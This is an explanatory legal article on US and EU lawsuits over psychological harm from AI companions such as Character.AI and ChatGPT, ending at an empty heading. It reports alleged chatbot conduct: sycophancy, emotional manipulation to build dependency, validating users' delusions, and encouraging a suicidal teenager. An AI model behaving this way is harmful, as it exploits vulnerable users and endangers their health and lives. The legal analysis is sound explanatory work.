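# Tort lawsuits over psychological harm from AI companions

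## What the lawsuits allege and what a tort claim must prove

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, such as Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters. Other people use a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT as a companion, though they may have first opened it for help with homework. Since October 2024, users and bereaved families in the United States have been suing the developers for psychological harm. They rely mainly on tort law, under which a court can order compensation or other relief for a civil wrong. Their lawyers have taken much of their approach from earlier suits against tobacco, opioid and social media companies.

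### The harms

Most of the complaints concern a death or a psychotic episode. In November 2025, lawyers asked the California courts to manage eight suits over ChatGPT together, and these suits are a fair sample of the complaints. The request led to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). According to the memorandum supporting the request, five of the suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The other three plaintiffs are adults who survived what their lawyers call "AI-related delusional disorder".

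In all eight cases, the lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in a way that fostered psychological dependency. They point to its lasting memory of intimate details, its humanlike displays of empathy, its tendency to prolong conversations, and its constant availability, which could displace relationships with other people. They also cite its sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The complaints describe dependency as leading to the injury, and none of them claims dependency alone as the injury.

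Many people could become dependent on a chatbot without becoming delusional or suicidal. Dependence here means harmful use that a person finds hard to reduce, whether or not a doctor would diagnose anything. It often goes with manipulation, which is influence that exploits a person's weaknesses or hides its purpose. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 accused it of manipulating users to raise engagement and build dependency, citing some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. The remaining kind of harm is reduced wellbeing short of illness, such as loneliness, low mood, bad sleep or neglected friendships.

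Private plaintiffs allege manipulation, but usually as the cause of a more serious harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of them, describes two clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, whom ChatGPT allegedly manipulated for months until they became psychotic. Charbel Habib blames the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026 on a change in the boy's beliefs. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports his account that conversations about ancient philosophy persuaded Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

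Dependence, manipulation and reduced wellbeing, when they lead to nothing worse, tend to be diffuse harms. Such harms are small or moderate for each person, affect many people and have several causes, so few individuals can prove them. Suppose a companion app has ten million users and causes one in twenty of them to sleep a little worse and see friends less often. If a court valued each person's loss at $1,000, the total for these 500,000 people would be $500 million. But an expert witness can cost many times $1,000, and most of those affected will also have had a break-up, a new job or a bad winter that could explain the same symptoms, so nobody sues. Real user numbers are larger. According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, and at that scale even a rare and mild effect would reach a great many people.

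The lawsuits are a poor sample of the harm because injury lawyers in the United States usually work for a share of the award, which gives them reason to prefer cases with large damages and stark facts. Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in May 2026 over a crisis that he survived, had spent months approaching firms that represent other ChatGPT plaintiffs. He says none took his case, and he filed a 54-page complaint without a lawyer, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. The firms may have had other reasons for turning him down. Still, if Hebert couldn't find a lawyer, someone whose only harm is greater loneliness probably won't either.

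### What a plaintiff has to prove

Consider a man who starts talking to a companion app after his divorce. A year later he talks to it for five hours a night, has stopped seeing his friends and is taking antidepressants. If he sues the developer for negligence, he has to prove four things, each to the standard of more likely than not:

- Duty: the developer owed him reasonable care.
- Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, perhaps by releasing a model after its own staff had warned that users were becoming attached to it.
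- Causation: this lack of care, and not just the divorce, led to his condition.
- Injury: he suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate.

In a negligence claim, most of the evidence on breach concerns what the company's staff knew, tested and decided. In a strict products liability claim, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. He must show that the company sold a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect injured him. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists defects in design, manufacture and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit, such as a cracked bottle, so the category fits poorly with software that a company supplies to everyone in the same form. Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases therefore allege design defects, which are dangers built into every unit that a safer feasible design would have reduced,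 or that make the product less safe than users expect. According to the same slides, some people regard products liability law as "highly punitive", which helps explain why developers insist that a chatbot is a service.

Failure to warn is a separate theory, and plaintiffs can plead it as either negligence or strict liability. The man argues that the developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not adequately warn of it. This claim can succeed even if the design could not have been better. He must show that a proper warning would have made a difference, which is difficult for someone who kept using the app after noticing that it was bad for him.

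A consumer protection claim alleges that a company violated a statute by deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. If the developer had advertised the app as good for lonely people while holding research suggesting it was not, the man might sue over the advertisement, but his remedies would be limited. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, which many of the ChatGPT plaintiffs invoke, a private person must have lost money or property to sue. They can recover that money or obtain an order to stop the practice, but they cannot get damages for distress. A state attorney general suing under such a statute can usually seek penalties without proving that any particular consumer became ill.

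Lawyers normally plead several of these theories at once so that the case can continue if one fails. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, over the death of their son Adam, has seven counts: design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, plus unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival action. A wrongful death claim compensates the family for its own loss, while a survival action pursues the claim that the dead person could have brought.

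Families in some of the death cases can also use a doctrine called negligence per se, which lets a plaintiff establish that the defendant was careless by showing that it violated a safety statute or a criminal law. Four of the eight plaintiffs in the 2025 memorandum rely on the section of California's penal code that forbids aiding or encouraging suicide. The three survivors do not use the doctrine. To use it, a person whose only complaint is dependence would first have to find a statute that forbids fostering dependence.

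A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a claim before anyone gathers evidence, by filing a demurrer in California's courts or a motion to dismiss in federal ones. When deciding, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. A plaintiff whose claim survives this stage has shown that the law would offer a remedy if those facts were true, but has not yet proved them.

### How courts handle many similar suits

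When many people sue the same company over the same product, courts can assign one judge to handle everything before trial, including the exchange of documents, the questioning of witnesses and legal arguments shared by the cases. Federal courts call this multidistrict litigation (MDL), and California calls it a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). Unlike in a class action, where a single suit decides the claims of a whole group, each plaintiff keeps a separate case and has to prove it.

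California judges decide whether to coordinate cases by weighing, among other things, how far common questions of fact or law predominate, how convenient one court would be for the parties and witnesses, and how likely separate judges would be to contradict one another. The courts have made this test fairly easy to meet. In *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), a trial judge refused to coordinate some 600 suits over breast implants because the implants, warnings and injuries all differed. The appeal court disagreed because the coordinating judge could separate out the cases that did not fit. The lawyers in the ChatGPT suits relied on this precedent, and their eight cases had more in common than the implant suits. All eight involved the same defendants and the same model, GPT-4o, and all the alleged harm dated from April 2025 or later.

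Coordinating lawsuits over diffuse harm solves only part of the cost problem. Thousands of plaintiffs can share the expense of finding out what a company knew and why it designed a chatbot as it did, but each must still pay to prove that the chatbot, and not something else, caused their own decline.

Few coordinated cases reach a jury. The judge and the parties choose some representative cases for early trials, called bellwethers. The verdicts don't bind the other plaintiffs, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining cases may be worth and negotiate settlements. Social media litigation is the nearest model. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, and the first federal bellwether, from an MDL with thousands of claims, was scheduled for 15 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability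 for Social Platforms* (2026). Choosing a representative case is difficult. That summer in Los Angeles, a plaintiffs' lawyer wanted to try the second and third bellwethers together, and a lawyer for Meta objected that they were "fundamentally different cases", as Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reported. Companies can make the same objection about almost any two people with a psychological injury.

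### The litigation up to December 2026

Two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, filed the first wrongful death suit of this kind in October 2024, against Character.AI, its founders and Google. By November 2025 they had six cases against Character.AI pending in federal courts. The first suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, got past a motion to dismiss in May 2025 and then settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

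The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and on 6 November the two organisations filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later suit, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it in a written order on 3 February, which created the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. The order covers twelve cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 after the hearing, perhaps because the plaintiffs had proposed another suit that Murphy excluded for lack of proper notice. Murphy also paused all argument over the adequacy of the complaints until a permanent judge took over.

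That judge is Ethan Schulman, also of the San Francisco court. At a hearing on 24 July 2026, when about two dozen suits were on file, plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect 50 or more. Microsoft was also a defendant by then. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. Schulman then appointed four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, and warned that he would replace them if they failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October, including those of Habib, Hill and Works, and expected them to join the group. The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's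 *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

One of the San Francisco cases arises from a killing followed by a suicide, and a second suit over the same events is in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit in favour of the state case. Seeborg let it continue in April 2026 and accused the company of "repeatedly" misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. In Florida, OpenAI faces a claim on behalf of a victim of a 2025 university shooting. The state also sued the company in June 2026, and eight other attorneys general followed on 14 October, so similar government claims are now before nine state courts.

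Much of the basic law is still open. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its San Francisco filings as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Whether that description is right was still a central question in the coordinated cases at the start of December. The judge in *Garcia* declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment, which left the question open. National Law Review also expected developers to invoke Section 230, a 1996 statute that stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of content supplied by others. Mondaq's survey, which appeared after *Garcia* had settled, found that courts had not yet adopted any general duty or theory of defect for AI systems. A ruling for the eight original ChatGPT plaintiffs would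 not settle whether dependence or lower wellbeing is enough by itself to support a claim, because each of them alleges more than that.

### The steps of a claim

A person who sues over psychological harm from an AI companion must get through seven steps. Courts do not always take them in this order, and judges often hear arguments about immunity first.

1. The injury is of a kind that courts compensate.
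2. The chatbot counts as a product, if the claim is one of strict liability, and the developer has no free-speech defence.
3. Neither Section 230 nor any other legal limit bars the claim.
4. The design was defective or the warning inadequate.
5. Companions are capable of causing this kind of harm. Lawyers call this general causation.
6. The companion did cause it in this plaintiff, which is specific causation.
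7. The plaintiff's own choices do not defeat the claim or reduce the award too far.

A plaintiff with a mild injury and an eventful life is most likely to fail at the first step or the sixth. Governments can avoid part of this difficulty by suing on behalf of a whole population, either under consumer protection statutes or for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Even a successful suit may not change the product much, because a company can pay a settlement and keep the design.

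## Deciding which psychological injuries can be compensated

American courts compensate injuries to the body almost as a matter of course, but they compensate injuries to the mind only under special conditions. Ranked from the easiest to recover for to the hardest, the injuries in the companion cases are:

1. Death. The family can bring wrongful death and survival claims. Even so, a California jury may award parents money for the loss of their child's love and company, but not for their own grief.
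2. Physical self-harm. Once a plaintiff proves a bodily injury, the damages also cover the distress that comes with it.
3. Diagnosed psychiatric illness, such as psychosis or major depression. Doctors can testify to it, but in many states a diagnosis is not enough.
4. Dependence without another diagnosis.
5. Loneliness, lost time or lower wellbeing.

The injuries are ordered by what courts require rather than by how much people suffer. Someone who loses three years of friendships because of a chatbot may be worse off than someone who recovers fully from a short psychotic episode.

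A lesser injury can also count toward compensation when the plaintiff has a more serious one. Michael Lines survived a suicide attempt, and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also accuses OpenAI of designing GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence. Lines called the chatbot his "bestie", and it replied that it would be there "forever and always". If he wins, a jury can take that dependence into account without deciding whether it would be an injury by itself. Lawyers therefore have little reason to plead dependence alone. In August, the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a suit against Character.AI and listed addiction among the possible injuries, along with depression, self-harm and sexual exploitation.

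### Why courts limit claims for emotional harm

The oldest limit is the physical-impact rule, which requires that the defendant caused some contact with the plaintiff's body. In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway* (1896), a team of horses stopped so close to a pregnant woman that she stood between their heads. She miscarried, and New York's highest court denied her damages because the horses had not touched her. Most states have dropped the rule, though Florida keeps a version of it. A chatbot cannot touch anyone, so a strict impact rule would bar almost every claim by a survivor without a bodily injury.

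Many courts moved to the zone-of-danger rule, which allows recovery if the defendant's carelessness put the plaintiff in immediate danger of bodily harm. The US Supreme Court adopted this rule for railway workers' claims under a federal statute in *Consolidated Rail Corp. v. Gottshall* (1994). Three years later, in *Metro-North v. Buckley*, it held that a pipefitter who had breathed asbestos dust at work and feared cancer could not recover for his distress unless he developed symptoms of a disease. A person who has used a manipulative chatbot for a year and is still well would be in much the same position.

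The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises such rules in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Three sections of the Restatement (Third) of Torts deal with emotional harm that does not result from the plaintiff's own bodily injury:

- Section 46 covers extreme and outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes severe emotional harm.
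- Section 47 covers negligence that causes serious emotional harm to the plaintiff directly. The negligence must either put the plaintiff in immediate danger of bodily harm or occur in a kind of activity or relationship where carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. The traditional examples are wrongly announcing a death and mishandling a corpse.
- Section 48 covers close relatives who witness a sudden, serious bodily injury as it happens. The wife of a man who slowly withdraws into a chatbot has no claim under it.

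The second half of section 47 looks like the best basis for a claim by a dependent user. Selling simulated affection to lonely people could plausibly be added to its list of sensitive activities, since the product is emotional attachment. Selling a general assistant is a less obvious addition, at least until the company learns that many people are confiding in the assistant.

California, where most of the ChatGPT suits are, reaches a similar result through its "direct victim" rule. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly diagnosed a woman with syphilis and told her to inform her husband. The marriage broke down and the husband sued. The state's supreme court let him claim without any physical injury, provided his distress was so serious that a reasonable person could not have coped with it. Later decisions narrowed the rule. Under *Burgess v. Superior Court* (1992),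 the defendant must have breached a duty to the plaintiff that it had taken on, that the law imposed, or that arose from their relationship. *Potter v. Firestone* (1993) added that nobody has a general duty to avoid causing distress. A defendant that has not taken on a duty concerning the plaintiff's emotional condition is liable only if it broke some other duty, nearly always in a way that threatened physical injury.

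A therapist takes on a duty of the first kind. In *Marlene F. v. Affiliated Psychiatric Medical Clinic* (1989), the same court let a mother sue over a therapist's sexual abuse of her son, because the therapist had been treating her as well. The divorced man who talks to a companion app for five hours a night would argue that the developer is in a similar position. If the company advertised the app as a cure for loneliness, he can argue that it took responsibility for his emotional state. If he had been using ChatGPT, OpenAI could reply that it sold him a general-purpose tool.

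Judges usually give three reasons for these limits, and the opinion in *Gottshall* relies on versions of all three. Emotional harm is easy to fake and hard to measure. It is also so common that claims could overwhelm the courts. And liability could be far out of proportion to the fault, since a moment's carelessness can upset many people.

The worry about proof has weakened, partly because psychiatric diagnosis has improved. In *Allen v. Bloomfield Hills School District* (2008), a Michigan appeal court accepted that a train driver's post-traumatic stress could be a "bodily injury" after doctors produced scans of his brain. Companion cases also have a fuller record of the defendant's conduct than most claims of emotional harm. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) on behalf of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, cites 300 hours of use in 21 days and more than 50 requests for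 a reality check, and includes screenshots of dated messages. The messages are much less useful for showing what the user's life would have been like without them.

Heavy liability is easier to justify as proportionate for a developer than for a driver who frightens a crowd. The driver was careless for a second, while the developer chooses the companion's design, can study the results and can change it for every user. But a companion may comfort most of its users while making some of them slightly lonelier, and a developer that had to compensate every user who had a bad month might withdraw it from the people it helps.

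The most serious difficulty in compensating diffuse harm is the number of potential claims. A court that accepted ordinary loneliness as an injury would have to find out how lonely each of the 500,000 mildly affected users in the earlier example was before using the companion. But it seems perverse to refuse a remedy because a company has hurt too many people, so this difficulty is a better argument for some collective procedure than for treating the harm as trivial.

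The limits also affect how plaintiffs write their complaints. The *Molien* court criticized the physical injury requirement for encouraging people to exaggerate their symptoms. A rule that favors claims involving danger similarly encourages a user who is dependent on an AI companion to focus the complaint on their worst episode.

### Hebert v. OpenAI and other survivors

Paul Hebert's suit, filed on 6 May 2026, comes closer to a claim about dependence than most of the others. According to Tech Observer, most other plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding allege harm related to psychosis, while Hebert alleges an "iatrogenic spiral" between March and August 2025. "Iatrogenic" normally describes harm caused by medical treatment, but Hebert uses it for harm that the product caused or made worse. In December 2025 he founded a support group, which AI Recovery Collective's *Tech Veteran Launches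 First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm* (2025) announced together with his book on how he "broke free" from chatbots.

Hebert's case rests on more than dependence. He alleges that the worst harm came in May 2025, during a crisis he calls the "Bunker Incident", when GPT-4o told him to lock down his home while he had a gun. He also says he sent OpenAI four written notices about suicide between June and August and received no reply. The six claims in his complaint do not all require the same kind of injury.

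His two negligence claims, for the design and the lack of warnings, are subject to the rule in *Potter*. He could use the Bunker Incident to meet it, because a design that steers an armed and frightened man into a lockdown arguably threatens physical injury. Without that incident, his claims would rest on six months of being unable to stop using the chatbot, and he would need to show that OpenAI had taken on a duty concerned with his emotional condition. Brooks's lawyers quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as admitting that many people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". That is good evidence that the company knew about such use, but knowledge alone doesn't show that it accepted responsibility for it.

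Courts have seldom had to decide whether distress alone is enough of an injury for the two strict liability claims. Hebert could cite *Kately v. Wilkinson* (1983), in which a California appeal court allowed users of a defective ski boat to claim for the distress of seeing it kill a friend. The case gives him only limited support, because the defect caused a physical injury, though to someone other than the plaintiffs.

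The fifth claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, does not require physical danger but has two other strict requirements. The distress must be severe, and in *Hughes v. Pair* (2009) the California Supreme Court held that worry, anxiety, an upset stomach and agitation were not severe enough. Most symptoms of a mild dependence would not qualify. The company must also have aimed its conduct at the plaintiff, or acted in his presence while aware of him, which is hard to show when it supplies the same software to hundreds of millions of people. Hebert's four notices could prove that OpenAI knew about him in particular, but he sent them after the crisis in May, so they can support a claim only for what he suffered after sending them.

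His last claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which does not allow damages for distress, so it is worth little more to him than any subscription fees he paid.

Hannah Madden, a 32-year-old who worked for a technology company, has a clearer psychiatric injury. Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes delusions that ended with her being involuntarily committed to psychiatric care. Hospital records should make it easier to show that her distress was serious, although she too must show danger or a special duty to succeed in negligence. She also left her job and ran up debts, allegedly after ChatGPT told her that "divine forces" would wipe them out. Californian courts do not usually award damages for purely financial losses in negligence or strict liability. She will therefore want to present the debts as a result of her illness, so that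 she can recover them in a personal injury claim.

Brooks has a better record of events but a weaker injury. He had no history of mental illness when ChatGPT convinced him that he had invented a new mathematics that could break encryption, and he wrote to security agencies to warn them. He stopped sleeping and eating properly and neglected his work, then recovered after Google's Gemini put the chance that his discoveries were real near zero. The account of his crisis mentions no hospital stay or doctor's diagnosis. It also describes nothing like Hebert's lockdown, so Brooks relies more on his relationship with OpenAI as a paying subscriber.

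Brooks does plead that OpenAI's failure to warn led him into an "unhealthy dependency" that displaced human relationships. He also asks for an order to make the design less habit-forming. But his complaint blames OpenAI for the loss of "her job and apartment" and ends with a request on behalf of "Allan Madden". His lawyers seem to have reused parts of Madden's complaint, and OpenAI will want to know which of the alleged injuries are Brooks's.

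Another plaintiff's account shows what evidence of dependence might look like. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that Rita Chesterton chatted with ChatGPT day and night about whether she might be autistic. She repeatedly asked it to stop ending its answers with questions and suggestions, but it soon resumed. Failed attempts to set limits help distinguish dependence from heavy use, and a jury can read them in the messages.

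### California's companion chatbot statute

A legislature can avoid the common law's limits by creating a new right to sue. California did so for some users with SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* by the law firm Perkins Coie. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so it probably covers general chatbots like ChatGPT.

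Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees and damages of either their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute does not define "injury in fact", but courts usually take it to mean a concrete harm to the particular plaintiff, which is much easier to prove than severe distress. Unlike the Unfair Competition Law, SB 243 does not also require a loss of money or property, so a month of lost sleep might be enough. Any injured "person" can sue, so a parent might have a claim as well as the user.

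The minimum award could make small claims worth bringing. Suppose an operator knows that a user is 15 but never sends the break reminders that the law requires at least every three hours. If the user chats for seven hours a day on 100 days, the operator fails to send 200 reminders. The minimum award is $200,000 if each missed reminder is a separate violation, but $1,000 if the missing feature is a single violation. The statute does not specify how to count violations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has attracted attention because of the large claims it could produce.

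Most dependent users would struggle to sue under the statute because a plaintiff must first identify a violation, and the statute imposes few duties. Operators must have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for users of all ages. They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and warn that companions may not suit some minors. Only users whom the operator knows to be minors get break reminders and protection against sexual material, so an adult who knows the chatbot is artificial but cannot stop using it has no duty to rely on.

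An earlier version of California's companion chatbot bill would have given dependent users both a right to sue and the safety statute they need for negligence per se. According to the July 2025 analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), the bill would then have required reasonable steps against strategies that maximise engagement by manipulating users emotionally. The legislature's summary of the September version describes narrower duties, and the final statute does not contain that requirement.

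The original ChatGPT plaintiffs and Hebert cannot easily use SB 243, because their injuries date from 2025, before it took effect. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, but Tech Justice Law's published list of claims for the October suits does not include SB 243. One reason may be that the statute regulates companies serving users in California, while the Habibs are a Lebanese family.

California has since strengthened the rules for children. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Adults may therefore get some of those protections by default. The new measures include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

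### The European Union's new directive

The EU has changed its general law on defective products instead. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Since developers keep replacing the models behind their chatbots, courts will have to decide when an updated companion counts as a new product.

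The Directive expressly treats software as a product, and liability does not depend on carelessness. It covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under the preamble, a medical professional must certify that the damage affects the person's general health and could require treatment. The preamble cites the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) as a guide. A claimant with such an illness does not also need to show an impact, a physical danger or a special relationship. If his doctor has diagnosed depression, the divorced man would pass this first step much more easily in Europe than in California.

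The diagnosis will matter a great deal in claims for dependence. The current ICD recognises gambling and gaming disorders, and a doctor might place severe dependence on a companion in its residual category for other addictive behaviours. A user who spends more time with a companion than he would like would not qualify on that basis alone. Loneliness is not a disease in the ICD either. National law decides whether someone who has proved a covered injury can also recover for distress.

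The Directive also makes a defect and its effects easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant material, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused any damage of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can get a presumption of a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely.

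The company can rebut all of these presumptions. None of them helps a claimant prove the injury itself, so they are of no use to someone whose loss the Directive does not recognise.

| Injury | Tort law in California | SB 243 | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or physical self-harm | Covered | Covered if a violation led to it | Covered |
| Diagnosed psychiatric illness | Covered if serious, usually with physical danger or a special duty | Covered if a violation led to it | Covered |
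| Dependence alone | Doubtful | Possible for minors, unlikely for adults | Only as a certified disorder |
| Loneliness, lost time, lower wellbeing | Almost never | Arguable for minors, unlikely for adults | Not covered |

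## Establishing that a chatbot is a product and answering the free-speech defence

EU legislation treats software as a product. In the United States, judges mostly have to decide case by case whether it is one, and the answer matters because strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, applies only to products. National Law Review expects OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service to be "dispositive" if a court accepts it. That goes too far, because the divorced man could still sue a service provider for negligence. Congress could settle the question nationally. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

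The free-speech defence could also defeat negligence claims. The First Amendment restricts only the government, but in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court held that state courts must respect it when they apply tort law between private parties. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most tort claims would fail unless the plaintiff could show incitement to violence. Incitement is speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, and hardly any conversation with a companion would meet that definition.

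### Books, games and apps

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeal court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The judges accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, since pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. They suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. This suggestion gives companion plaintiffs limited help, because they usually complain that the software did what its developer intended.

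Courts made the same distinction for entertainment. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the 14-year-old gunman had used. Another federal appeal court held that the ideas in those media were not products, and that the companies owed no duty in negligence because they could not have foreseen the shooting. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), the same court had already rejected a claim closer to the companion cases, in which a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* relies on *Winter* to argue that a chatbot's outputs are not products either.

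Some judges have been more willing to call an app a product when the complaint is about how it works. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial judge let the product claim continue because the alleged defect was in the app rather than in any idea it expressed. A federal judge took a similar approach to social media in 2023, considering each feature separately, although a California state judge had found earlier that year that Facebook was more like a service. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing from the defence side, still say the prevailing theory is that software is not a product.

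Lyft's app could distract a driver regardless of the words on the screen. An AI companion does nearly everything through words, so it is much harder to separate how it works from the ideas it expresses.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, then rated for ages 12 and up, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one imitating Daenerys Targaryen, which professed love for him and asked him to stay faithful. Some of his conversations with the characters were sexual. He gave up basketball, spent more time alone in his room and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024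 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the character what it would think if he came home to it right then. It encouraged him to, and he died by suicide soon afterwards.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with Google and the app's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Her claims included strict liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and negligence per se under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child. All the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was a service rather than a product. In a motion reproduced in George Mason University's slides, Character Technologies likened the case to earlier failed suits over music, films and games.

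Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took Garcia's allegations as true when ruling on their motions in *Order* (2025), which she signed on 20 May.

To decide whether the app was a product, Conway separated the allegations about content from those about design. The content allegations included the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The design allegations included the lack of age checks and reporting tools, users' inability to exclude indecent material, and human mannerisms such as typing "uhm". She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The conversations may have been what finally harmed Sewell, but she thought the alleged design defects had made them possible.

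She had little Florida authority for this, only the trial court's ruling on Lyft and a recommendation in a case about the dating app Grindr. The parties ended the Grindr case before any judge had adopted the recommendation.

Conway let Character Technologies base its free-speech defence on its users' right to receive speech, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained what made the chatbot's output similarly expressive.

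Conway then turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett asked whether a human has made any expressive choice when a company lets a large language model decide which posts to remove. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that situation, and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

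Google was a defendant because Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, while working there. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with computing power, and in 2024 it rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to pursue Google in two ways:

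- As the maker of a component: Google had allegedly contributed the underlying model and taken a substantial part in building it into the app.
- For aiding and abetting: Google's own research allegedly gave it actual knowledge of the danger, and it had tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs.

The law professor Eric Goldman worries in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the component theory might make a company strictly liable for whatever others build with its model. Garcia's allegations were narrower, since they described a supplier closely involved in this app.

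Conway dismissed only one claim outright, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact to find conduct outrageous enough, and all the conduct here happened through a screen. It was also aimed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present. The negligence claims survived because releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. That reasoning does not depend on a special relationship with each user, so it could help people with milder injuries, if the law compensates those injuries.

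### The settlement and the rulings since

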